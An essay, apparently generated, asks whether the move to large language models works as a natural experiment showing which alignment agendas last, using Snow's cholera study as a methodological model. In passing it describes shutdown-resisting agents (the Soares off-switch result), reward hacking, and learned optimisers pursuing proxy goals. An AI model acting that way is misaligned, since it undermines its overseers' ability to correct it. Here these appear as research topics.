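# The shift to large language models as a natural experiment in which alignment research lasts, and the limits of that reading

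## Alignment research before 2020 and the shift to large language models

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the field from scattered speculation in the twentieth century, through a period of decision theory and online argument in the 2000s, to a discipline with laboratories and benchmarks after about 2014. For nearly all of that time, the systems that worried researchers did not exist, so they had to make assumptions about what those systems would look like.

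In the late 2010s, a common assumption in alignment research was that general AI would be a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. By the end of 2022, the leading candidate for general AI was the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a very large body of human writing to predict text. Some earlier alignment research stayed in use after this change, and some faded. The differences between the research that lasted and the research that faded may help predict what will last through the next change of architecture.

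### The main agendas before 2020

An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own problem, methods and proponents. *My research agenda and work*, a post on the Alignment Forum (an online venue for the field), sorts most alignment work into empirical study of current systems and theory about idealised agents. Before 2020, the theory was a fairly coherent programme, while everything else was a mixture of work that made quite different assumptions about future AI.

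The theoretical work, usually called agent foundations, was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Its members thought that nobody understood goals and decisions well enough to specify a safe agent. They worked on this problem with mathematics and philosophy, and had in mind an ideal maximiser of expected utility rather than any particular training method. Nate Soares and colleagues, for example, studied an agent with an off switch. As Burden explains their result, the agent resists shutdown if its designers attach too little value to shutdown, provokes its overseers into pressing the switch if they attach too much, and takes large risks if they balance the two. The programme was also a bet about architecture. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recalls that in 2015 its writers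 saw plenty of research to do without modern AI systems, and doubted that gradient descent (the method of small repeated corrections that trains neural networks) was a promising route to a friendly superintelligence.

Other researchers started from a more practical problem, the difficulty of writing a formula for how well an agent is doing at a task such as scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, fitted a reward function to their choices and trained the agent to maximise it. The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. The method later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

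Researchers pursuing a related agenda tried to infer the goal from people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain demonstrations of a task. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game in which both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Such games, known as assistance games, rely on an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the reward and acts accordingly. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case in which the person's only move is to state a preference.

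Work on side effects began from the observation that an agent rewarded for only one result has no incentive to avoid disturbing other things along the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is faster than going around it. Researchers tried reducing the agent's reward according to how much change it caused, and they tested safety problems of this kind in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. This work assumed an agent with an explicit reward and an environment whose state researchers could measure. Burden also notes the problem that some tasks require large changes to the world.

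Around 2018, researchers proposed three oversight protocols, procedures that help people judge AI output they could not judge unaided. In amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces small enough to check, AI systems learn the pieces, and another system learns to imitate the combined result, because running the whole tree of subtasks every time would take too much computation. In recursive reward modelling, a related method, systems that people have already trained help them evaluate the next one. In debate, two systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a former OpenAI researcher, calls the three "maybe-probably-equivalent". They required little of the underlying architecture except that it be trainable, though debate also needed a system that could argue, which no system in 2018 could do well.

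Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally. Training produces a network of millions of numbers, and nobody designed what those numbers do. Chris Olah and colleagues studied individual artificial neurons in image-recognition networks and the connections between them, and found neurons that detect curves and others that detect dogs' heads. The approach required a neural network whose internals researchers could inspect, and the early examples came from vision.

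Image classifiers were also the usual subject of work on adversarial robustness. An alteration too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers searched systematically for these alterations, added the altered images to the training data and tried to prove limits on what an attacker could achieve. They mostly assumed a classifier with a fixed list of labels and an attacker who could change each pixel only slightly. Many of these researchers came from computer security or ordinary machine learning and would not have called their work alignment research.

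Training selects a network by its score, regardless of how the network achieves it. The worry about learned optimisers is that a network might come to run its own search, aimed at a goal that merely coincided with the training objective, and keep pursuing that goal when the two differ. Most of the work before 2020 was conceptual and concerned any system produced by a powerful training process, usually illustrated with reinforcement-learning agents. Burden, who treats the problem as one of "inner alignment", still considered it unclear in 2023 how much of a concern it would be in practice.

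### From rewards in games to pretraining on text

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, described the older expectation in a December 2022 post, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. A few years earlier, he wrote, it had looked as if artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come from agents that started with no knowledge and learned by playing many different games, often with or against other agents. Such agents would pursue simple scores such as survival or victory and know little about human values, so aligning them would take a great deal of effort. The expectation was reasonable at the time, because reinforcement-learning agents had reached human level in most Atari games and had beaten world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2.

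RLHF began in this setting. In the method of Christiano and colleagues three processes ran side by side. The agent acted in its environment and trained to maximise a predicted reward. The program cut pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, out of the agent's behaviour and showed them to a contractor, who picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A separate neural network learned to predict those choices, and its output was the reward the agent trained on. The link between reward and choice was a formula from the statistics of ranking:

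P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Here R(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of one unit gives about 73 percent. Training adjusted the reward network to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. New comparisons had to be collected throughout training to keep the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward network.

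Pretraining a language model doesn't require an environment or a reward. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually followed. The model learns about things like arithmetic and manners because doing so helps it predict text. Researchers found that prediction error falls along a regular curve, a power law, as model size, the amount of text and computing power increase. Burden reports that some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. This gave developers reason to expect that a larger model would be better before they built it.

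The resulting model was also more general than game-playing agents had been. Developers had mostly trained a separate model for each task. With a pretrained language model, they could instead train it briefly on examples of the task (fine-tuning) or describe the task in its input without further training (prompting). OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, could add numbers, summarise, answer questions and write poetry from prompts alone.

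Reinforcement learning remained in use, but as a late stage of training a language model rather than the whole of an agent's training. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that people had written, fitting a reward network to people's rankings of the model's own answers, and then training the model against that reward. The formula above still applies, with two written answers in place of the two video clips. According to OpenAI's announcement, which *What just happened?* quotes, raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to that of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

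The biggest change for alignment was in how much a system learned about people before anyone tried to align it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from millions of games against itself and had no chance to learn anything about people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recounts that in 2019 the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether anyone could ever get an AI to understand human values. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about human values before anyone tries to align it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, told Transformer that such a model "understands human values fairly innately now". A model may understand a value without acting on it, so the alignment problem remained. But an agenda whose whole purpose was to get information about human goals into a machine that had none now had to deal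 with models that already had much of that information.

Explicit rewards and small worlds with a measurable state are no longer central, but other assumptions still hold. Language models are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and people still judge their output.

### When the shift happened

The shift took place over several years. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, dates from 2017, as does the preference-learning paper by Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI's first GPT model followed in 2018. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 but at first withheld the full model, which started an argument about publication norms, and GPT-3 came in 2020. InstructGPT appeared early in 2022 and ChatGPT at the end of that year.

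Later accounts date the shift differently. The survey *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) places the paradigm shift at GPT-3, because that model could pick up a task from a few examples. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) treats discussion of alignment from before about 2022, when language models became widely available, as belonging to a different era. A Princeton course on language models was already covering alignment on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *AI Alignment and LLMs*, Wood-Thomas (2022) introduced the subject to the class, with InstructGPT as one of the examples the students had already seen.

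A handful of people inside the companies, several of them alignment researchers, had changed their minds before most of the field noticed the shift. *What just happened?* reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote an unpublished document in about 2018 arguing that scaling up computation would carry AI most of the way, and that Leike gave a talk to DeepMind's safety team in 2019 arguing for AGI in roughly six years on similar grounds. The writer recalls that almost nobody at DeepMind apart from Shane Legg, one of its founders, was sympathetic.

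The date chosen for the shift affects the comparison. If the shift began with the transformer in 2017, then debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling and most of the work on learned optimisers came after its start, and the researchers had at least some chance to anticipate the rise of large language models. If it happened with ChatGPT, then OpenAI's first papers applying RLHF to language models count as research from before the shift, and it is unsurprising that research on language models remained useful for them. A range of roughly 2018 to 2022 avoids both extremes, but some agendas said to have lasted through the shift then began during it.

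The date chosen for the shift also affects forecasts of the next one. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting language models from the transformer, nine years ago, it predicts the next advance of that size in nine years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. These figures fit a rule under which a paradigm that is t years old has a probability of t/(t + s) of lasting at least s more. Counting from GPT-3 would shorten the two periods to six and two years, and counting from ChatGPT would shorten them to about four years and sixteen months. None of these numbers deserves much weight, but people who fund research over five or ten years do have to allow for another change.

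### The inference, and why people find it attractive

In its strongest defensible form, the argument starts from the premise that most of the people who framed the earlier agendas did not know language models would take over, so they could not have tailored their work to these models. The shift then reached every agenda within a few years, and only some of the work lasted. If the work that lasted had a trait that the rest lacked, and had it before the shift, then the trait probably helped it to last. Research with that trait therefore stands a better chance of surviving the next change of architecture, and a funder who cannot tell what that architecture will be should fund some of it as a hedge. The argument allows for exceptions because the trait only has to raise the odds of lasting, and a moderate effect would be enough to influence how a funder divides a budget.

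The natural-experiment reading can also point to a mechanism, which makes it better than a bare correlation. The formula that turns comparisons into a reward uses two pieces of behaviour and a person's choice between them, and nothing in it is specific to games or robots. A side-effect penalty needs a measure of how much the agent has changed the world compared with what would otherwise have happened, and that measure is hard to define for a system whose output is a paragraph of advice.

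The trait associated with lasting research needs to be chosen carefully. Independence from any architecture is the obvious candidate, and agent foundations had more of it than anything else before 2020, but its relevance to current AI is disputed. An early contributor to the agenda, commenting on another instalment of *What just happened?*, sees little connection between it and the AIs now under development, while the series' writer is excited about it as a way of aligning neural networks. A narrower trait is more defensible, namely that the method requires only something any capable AI system is likely to supply, such as output that people can compare. A proponent of the inference would have to show that people could have recognised this trait in 2017, since I-told-you-so arguments are easy to construct once the outcome is known.

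The shift is appealing as a natural experiment partly because nobody could run such an experiment deliberately. Someone would have to assign traits to research programmes at random, let the programmes develop for several years and then replace the architecture under the whole field. Without that, people who want to know which research will last have to rely on argument, and argument had not settled the matter before the shift. Paul Christiano, the first author of the preference-learning paper, was then defending work on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that people build without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. *What just happened?* describes him as answering some people who held that nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, and others who thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Each position implied different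 choices about careers and grants. An actual change of architecture looks like a chance to find out who was right.

Four doubts stand in the way of that reading.

The same people brought the ideas to language models. Christiano, Leike and Amodei co-wrote the 2017 preference paper and later worked on language models at OpenAI. Tom Brown, another co-author, is the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Capable and well-placed researchers might have found a use on language models for whatever they had been working on before. If so, RLHF survived at least as much because of them as because of any trait of the method.

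People also defined success after the shift to language models. An agenda now naturally counts as durable if companies use it on these models, but someone setting the criteria in 2017 might have asked for theorems, or for robots that avoid side effects such as knocking over a vase.

Funding followed fashion and had never been evenly distributed. Timelines Wiki lists two 2017 grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field: $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The first went to a whole company and the second to a research institute, so the eight-to-one ratio doesn't measure what each agenda received. Still, an agenda with merit can fade because there is no money for salaries, and a fashionable one can continue with very little merit.

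The shift also happened only once. All the agendas went through the same change, towards systems that read and write text, so an agenda that seems durable in general may only have been a good fit for text.

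## Setting up the comparison: what a natural experiment needs

A natural experiment is an event outside the investigator's control that exposes some units and not others in a way close to random. The units can be people, houses or research agendas. The investigator then compares what happened to the exposed and unexposed groups. The classic case comes from Victorian London, and the LLM shift differs from it in most details.

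### Snow's two water companies

In *On the mode of communication of cholera* (1855), the physician John Snow argued that people caught cholera by swallowing water contaminated with sewage. Two companies had laid pipes down the same streets of south London, and during the epidemic of 1849 both pumped dirty water from the Thames. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept pumping from Battersea. When cholera returned in 1854, next-door neighbours were drinking water from different parts of the river.

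Snow got the addresses of the dead from the General Register Office and went from house to house asking who supplied the water. Many tenants didn't know, because their landlords paid the rates. In those cases he took a sample home and added silver nitrate, which reacts with salt. The Battersea water had about forty times as much salt in it as the water from Thames Ditton, so the test could tell the two apart. For the first seven weeks of the epidemic he reported these figures:

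| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 59 |

(The last rate seems to be an error, since his own counts give 55.) In the first four weeks the ratio was even higher, at 71 deaths per 10,000 houses against 5.

Snow could attribute this gap to the water partly because the exposure was well defined. A house got its water from one company or the other, and a receipt or a chemical test could show which.

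Snow also had a comparable group without the exposure, because both companies supplied rich and poor households, in both large and small houses. The 1849 epidemic gave him a baseline. Between 1849 and 1854, deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458 in the sub-districts that Southwark and Vauxhall alone supplied, and fell from 3,905 to 2,547 in those that both companies supplied.

The assignment of houses to companies was close to random. An owner or occupier had chosen the supplier years earlier, when the companies were competing for customers. Neither company was selling Thames Ditton water yet, so nobody could have chosen a supplier for it. Some 300,000 people ended up in one group or the other "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge".

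The outcome was also fixed in advance. Registrars recorded cholera deaths for their own purposes, and Snow could not redefine death after seeing his results. He learned of each death before he learned which water company supplied the house, so his theory might have influenced how he classified doubtful houses. The receipts and the silver test guarded against this bias, and he printed a list of the first 334 deaths so that anyone could check.

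A natural experiment also requires that one unit's exposure does not affect another unit's outcome. Snow's case falls short because cholera is contagious, and a sick family with Battersea water could infect neighbours who had the clean supply. Snow expected this. The death rate in Southwark and Vauxhall houses was fourteen times that in Lambeth houses in the first four weeks, between eight and nine times over the first seven, and about five times in the seven weeks after that. He attributed the narrowing to cholera reaching Lambeth customers by routes other than their water supply. Contagion made the two groups more alike, which biased the comparison against his conclusion, but the gap was still large enough to be obvious.

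Even Snow's famous death rates are partly a comparison between neighbourhoods. Parliament had published only the total number of houses that each company supplied, so he couldn't calculate rates for the mixed streets alone. Of the 1,263 deaths in the Southwark and Vauxhall row, 738 came from sub-districts where the Lambeth Company had no customers.

### Potential outcomes, and the quantity people want

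Statisticians express the logic of such comparisons with potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended beyond randomised trials. For a house i, let Y_i(1) be what happens if it gets Battersea water and Y_i(0) what happens if it gets Thames Ditton water, with 1 standing for a death and 0 for none. The effect of the water on that house is

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

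Nobody can observe this difference, because a house has only one supply at a time. An investigator can estimate the average difference over many houses by using the death rate in the Lambeth houses as the rate the Southwark and Vauxhall houses would have had with clean water. This works if a house's supplier was unrelated to how vulnerable its residents were. On Snow's figures, the estimate is 315 − 37, or 278 extra deaths per 10,000 houses.

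For research agendas, two things could have been different: whether the agenda had some trait T, and whether the shift happened. Let Y_i(t, s) be 1 if agenda i lasts and 0 if it fades, where t is 1 if it has the trait and s is 1 if the shift comes. (What counts as lasting is a hard question in itself.) The people who cite the LLM shift as evidence want to know

effect of T given a shift = average over agendas of [Y_i(1, 1) − Y_i(0, 1)]

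In words, this is the change in an agenda's chance of survival that the trait causes, given that a shift takes place.

This differs from the effect of the shift itself, which is Y_i(t, 1) − Y_i(t, 0). Estimating that effect would require some agendas that were not exposed to the shift, as the Lambeth Company's customers were not exposed to the sewage, but the shift reached every alignment agenda within a few years. Agendas also fade without such a shift, because students graduate or a problem turns out to be a dead end. Interest in penalties for side effects might have faded by 2022 even if nobody had trained a large language model.

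One could look for an unexposed group outside alignment research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions engineers who formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the rise of language models probably made little difference to that kind of work. But those engineers had different training, employers and standards of proof, so they are not comparable. One could also use each agenda's own past as a baseline, as Snow used 1849, but several of the agendas were new in 2018 and had hardly any past to use.

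That leaves a comparison between agendas with different traits that all went through the same event. It is as if the Lambeth Company had never moved its intake and Snow had compared households that boiled their water with households that didn't. He might well have found fewer deaths in the households that boiled it. But the households that could afford the fuel might also have been less crowded and better fed, so he could not have told from his figures how much of the gap was due to boiling.

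The same difficulty can be written as an equation. The observed gap is the share of agendas with the trait that lasted, minus the share without it that lasted, and

observed gap = effect of T on the agendas that have it + head start

The head start is how much the two groups would have differed if neither had had the trait. Suppose three of four agendas with the trait lasted and one of four without it, a gap of 50 percentage points. If two of the four agendas with the trait would have lasted without it, perhaps because they had better-placed staff, then the head start is 25 points and the trait is responsible for only the other 25. Random assignment makes the head start zero on average, but researchers chose the traits of their alignment agendas, so the observed gap is a correlation until someone estimates the head start another way.

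Y_i(0, 1) may also be meaningless for some agendas. A plumber could have connected any house in Southwark to the other company's pipe, and it would still have been the same house. It is much less clear what agent foundations would be if it depended on a particular training method, since independence from training methods is most of what defines it. If removing the trait means losing the agenda, the trait's effect on that agenda is undefined.

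The comparison makes more sense between approaches that the same researcher could have chosen for the same problem. In 2016, someone who wanted to train an agent on limited human feedback could have learned a model of the human's judgements or used the unlabelled episodes to improve the agent's estimates of future reward.

### Agendas compete for the same researchers

Alignment research was a small field before the shift. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* catalogued research on the safety of transformative AI in December 2020. It included 92 technical papers from 2019, 73 of them from organisations focused on safety. Riedel and Deibel also mention that authors moved between organisations a fair amount. When one agenda in a field this small starts to do well, many of the people who join it are likely to come from the others.

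This breaks the rule against interference, and it can distort the comparison more here than contagion did in Snow's case. Suppose twelve researchers work on three agendas, four on each, and an agenda lasts if it keeps at least three people. Only agenda A has the trait. After the shift, A turns out to be easy to apply to language models, and two researchers leave each of the other agendas to join it. A now has eight people and lasts, while B and C have two each and do not. The observed gap in survival between agendas with and without the trait is 100 percentage points.

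But A would have lasted without the trait, because nobody would have moved and it would have kept its four researchers. The trait's only effect was to end B and C. If all three agendas had had it, nobody would have had a reason to move and all three would have lasted. A funder who saw only the 100-point gap would badly overestimate how much the trait helps an agenda that has it.

Agenda A's outcome now depends on the traits of all three agendas, so it has to be written Y_A(t_A, t_B, t_C). Each agenda has eight potential outcomes under a shift instead of two. With ten agendas, each would have 1,024, and we observe only one of them.

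Contagion made Snow's two groups more alike and so hid part of the effect, whereas competition for staff pushes the groups apart and can produce a gap even if the trait did nothing for the agendas that had it. Agendas can also help each other. Recursive reward modelling, for instance, builds on reward models trained from human feedback, so it could benefit from the success of RLHF. Choosing agendas more carefully can't remove these effects, because all the agendas drew on the same pool of people. The best available remedy is to record who moved where, and to be slow to blame an agenda's ideas for its failure when its staff left for a neighbouring one.

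### Fixing the list before looking at the outcomes

Snow started from the registrars' list of deaths, which didn't depend on his theory. The equivalent here is a list of the research that existed before the shift, including work that nobody talks about any more. A list written from memory would be biased towards research that lasted, because people remember RLHF from still using it but would have to look up a proposal from 2016 that led nowhere.

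Over-representing survivors makes research in general look more durable than it was. That alone need not create a false link between survival and a trait, but forgetting failures unevenly can. Suppose there were forty lines of research, twenty with the trait and twenty without, and five in each group lasted, so the trait made no difference. Someone now remembers all ten survivors, ten of the failures without the trait, because these are the standard cautionary tales, and only two of the failures with it. Because of this uneven forgetting, five of the seven remembered lines with the trait lasted (71 percent), compared with five of the fifteen without it (33 percent).

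This kind of forgetting is quite likely. People retell the story of side-effect penalties because it is a good example of research that depended too much on its setting. Amodei and colleagues also suggested limiting the maximum reward an agent can receive. Reward capping requires only that an architecture have a numerical reward, and it would be easy to leave out of a list drawn up today.

To avoid this, an investigator should choose a cut-off date, take a list that somebody had compiled by then, and decide what counts as one item. They should then use what each item's proponents wrote at the time to judge whether it has the trait, and only afterwards look at what lasted. The judgement about traits is the hardest step to protect from hindsight, because anyone competent to make it already knows how things turned out. Documents from the period help. Amodei and colleagues wrote that some of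 their problems "only make sense in the context of RL", so an investigator can record that dependence on reinforcement learning without relying on hindsight.

Several lists from the period differ in purpose and coverage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets out five problems: side effects, reward hacking (an agent earning reward in a way its designers didn't intend), scalable oversight (supervising an agent when proper evaluation takes too much time or money to do often), safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift (behaving sensibly on inputs unlike the training data). Its early date is a strength, because the problems were plainly not chosen with chatbots in mind. The paper illustrates them with a cleaning robot and describes systems that only give recommendations to people as having relatively limited potential to cause harm.

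Because the list is early, it also leaves a lot out. Debate and amplification came later. Transparency, which covers what is now called interpretability, gets one line under related problems, even though Chris Olah was one of the paper's two lead authors. MIRI's work appears under related efforts, described as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. Treating the five problems as the whole field would omit two of the agendas that matter most to the argument.

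Riedel and Deibel's database is much larger. They aimed to include nearly every paper, book and report that seventeen safety-focused organisations produced between 2016 and 2020, which came to about 360 items. The database has about 570 more items, including older work, blog posts and research from other organisations, but its coverage of these is less complete. They released a static copy on the day of publication, so nobody can revise that list with hindsight.

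Their inclusion rules affect which work appears, though. A paper had to be motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and they left out anything that people would probably have written without that concern, which removes much of the work on adversarial robustness. Blog posts had to have become somewhat notable in the community, which favors work that lasted, since a post forgotten by 2020 would not qualify. This bias matters most for agendas whose proponents published mainly on forums. MIRI had also stopped publishing its research by default, so its later work is mostly missing for reasons unrelated to its quality.

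In their database, Riedel and Deibel replaced a preprint's date with the date of formal publication once there was one, so *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision-theory paper available since at least 2017, is listed under 2020. An investigator who wants only research from before GPT-3 would have to check such cases by hand. They would also have to sort the research into agendas, because the database divides it only into technical work and "meta" work such as forecasting and governance.

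Riedel and Deibel's database drew on two ongoing sources that could fill some of the gaps. These are the Alignment Newsletter, for which Rohin Shah kept a spreadsheet of summaries, and the AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison, which a writer called Larks had published yearly since 2016 to help donors. The yearly editions are particularly useful. The 2017 edition, for example, predates OpenAI's first GPT model but should be late enough to include the preference-learning paper by Christiano and colleagues. Because the database drew on both sources, an item that appears in all three has not been found three times independently.

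Even lists made before the end of the shift use different categories. As *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains, Ortega and Maini divided the field in 2018 into specification, robustness and assurance, where assurance covers whether people can interpret a system and switch it off. Interpretability was thus part of a main category, after being a side note two years earlier.

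By 2022 the headings had changed again. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses the 2016 paper alongside a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose four unsolved problems are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system). Side effects and safe exploration no longer have their own headings, so someone who started from the 2022 list could leave out what happened to them.

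This comparison would be much easier to do properly for the next shift, because the list can be fixed now. One candidate is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May 2026 and sets out research problems that participants considered top priorities. Because it doesn't cover everything people are working on, it would need a catalogue of actual research beside it.

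### Five problems, thirty methods or 170 papers

Even with a fixed list, somebody has to decide what to count, and the 2016 paper shows how much depends on that choice. It has five problems and, on a straightforward count, thirty proposed methods: five for side effects, ten for reward hacking, six each for scalable oversight and safe exploration, and three broad families for distributional shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the 2016 paper as a survey of 170 papers.

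The use of RLHF on language models is one success, but the 2016 list has no entry under that name. Under scalable oversight, the list proposes training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions where the real reward is missing, and it cites one earlier paper that used direct human feedback. Under reward hacking, it proposes training a fixed reward function in advance, separately from the agent's interaction with its environment. OpenAI did something close to both when it trained InstructGPT.

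| Unit | Items in the 2016 list | Items matching RLHF | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Method | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Paper | 170 | 1 | 0.6% |

The same historical fact gives a success rate of 40 percent or of less than 1 percent, depending on the denominator. One speaker could say that "two of the five problems" led to something important, and another that "nearly all the proposals" went nowhere, while both describe the same list. Neither rate estimates how much alignment research lasted, since other entries may have lasted too.

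The choice of unit can also distort comparisons between agendas. If a problem counts as having lasted whenever at least one of its methods did, then problems with more methods have more chances. Suppose each method independently has a probability p of lasting. A problem with n methods then lasts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10 percent, reward hacking, with its ten methods, would have a 65 percent chance of lasting, and distributional shift, with its three families, would have a 27 percent chance. On average, 2.3 of the five problems, or 45 percent, would last, although only a tenth of the methods would. Reward hacking would look more than twice as durable as distributional shift only because the paper lists more ideas for it.

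Papers are the easiest items to list mechanically because they have dates and authors, but counting them gives more weight to topics on which people published more. Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of their five problems, so it would count for more for that reason alone. Their references also include econometrics from 1949 and a book about technology and prosperity, neither of which is alignment research. An investigator would have to remove these by hand, and each removal is another point at which hindsight could bias the result.

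For a question about traits, the method is probably the best unit, because the traits belong to methods. The six methods for scalable oversight, for example, differ in how closely they are tied to reinforcement learning. Predicting a person's evaluations can carry over to written answers fairly directly, while hierarchical reinforcement learning needs an agent that delegates actions to sub-agents. Comparing methods within one problem also holds some other things constant, such as the researchers' goal.

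Thirty methods provide less evidence than thirty independent ones would, however, because methods for the same problem tend to share researchers and assumptions. Four of the six under scalable oversight, for example, are variants of one setup, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time. Survey statisticians use a standard formula to correct for this. If n items fall into groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, the items carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For thirty methods in groups of six with a correlation of one half, that is between eight and nine.

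## Deciding what counts as survival, and at what date

An investigator needs a survival measure, a stated rule for deciding whether a piece of research lasted through the shift. Snow could use deaths that registrars recorded regardless of his views about water, but nobody keeps a comparable record for research agendas. People who discuss this episode tend to switch between rules without saying so.

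### Five measures and five agendas

At least five rules are defensible:

- Researchers still study the problem, by whatever method.
- People still use the method on current AI systems, in a form its inventors would recognise.
- People still use the concepts when they reason about current systems.
- The results still hold, so the proofs are valid and the experiments would come out the same way again.
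- The work reduced risk, compared with a world in which nobody had done it.

The table applies these rules to five of the pre-2020 agendas. The verdicts are judgements as of 2026, and several are debatable. Bold type marks a verdict that differs from the one to its left.

| Agenda | Problem studied | Method used | Concepts used | Results hold | Risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Disputed** |
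| Debate | Yes | **Rarely** | **Yes** | Yes | **Not shown** |
| Side-effect penalties | Unclear | **No** | **Yes** | Yes | **Not shown** |
| Agent foundations | Yes | **No** | **Yes** | Yes | **Disputed** |
| Interpretability | Yes | **Partly** | **Yes** | Yes | **Not shown** |

RLHF does well in every column but the last, where its effect on safety is open to dispute. OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, which is a modest gain in safety. It also made language models much more pleasant to use, and anyone who thinks the resulting products sped up a race towards more dangerous AI can count that success as a harm. Even whether the method has survived depends on how much change to allow. In 2017 people supplied all the comparisons. Developers now leave some of that work to AI models that judge answers against written principles, and a strict investigator could call this a successor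 to RLHF.

Debate is close to the reverse case. Researchers still work on how to supervise systems that people can't evaluate unaided, but training by debate has not become a standard part of how developers build models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that baseline methods for this kind of oversight had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. The original 2018 proposal included a proof that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle much harder questions than they could alone. The proof still holds, but it is about as far from practice as it was in 2018, since no real debater plays perfectly.

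Side-effect research survives if the test is whether its results still hold, because a penalty that stopped a simulated agent from smashing a vase in a gridworld would still stop it today. Hardly anyone applies such penalties to language models, but the concept is recognisable in worries about software agents deleting files nobody asked them to touch. Agent foundations fares similarly, for a different reason. Its theorems are true of the ideal agents they describe, but people still argue about whether those agents resemble anything developers are building.

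Interpretability researchers carried their general approach over to language models but had to change many of the techniques. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found are still in the image networks they studied.

The columns give very different survival rates. All five agendas survive if survival means that the results hold or that the concepts are still used. If it means that the method is still used, RLHF survives, interpretability partly survives, and the other three don't. None clearly survives if it means that the work reduced risk. A measure that gives the same result for every agenda also can't show which traits help an agenda last, because the outcomes don't differ.

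The choice of measure nearly determines which trait seems to make research last. Anyone who scores agendas by whether their results still hold will find that independence from architecture helps, because a change in how developers train networks can't make a theorem about ideal agents false. Scoring agendas by their use on language models instead favours methods that need only outputs people can compare, since language models produce those.

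A funder presumably cares most about whether a method reduces risk. Adoption is a proxy for that, as a drug's effect on cholesterol is for its effect on heart attacks, and it can mislead because developers adopt methods that make their models better products. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers, so RLHF would probably have spread even if it had done nothing for safety.

Measuring the reduction in risk directly would mean comparing the actual world with one in which the research never happened, and experts' risk estimates don't help much with this. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. But the article's reasons for optimism include the human values that models pick up in pretraining and progress gradual enough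 for researchers to correct mistakes, neither of which is an achievement of a pre-2020 alignment agenda. Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says in the same article that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. If he is right, the most important test for this measure hasn't happened yet.

### Counting papers at conferences

Whether researchers still study a problem seems the easiest of these measures to apply, because one can count papers. The most detailed count so far is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm. It covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025.

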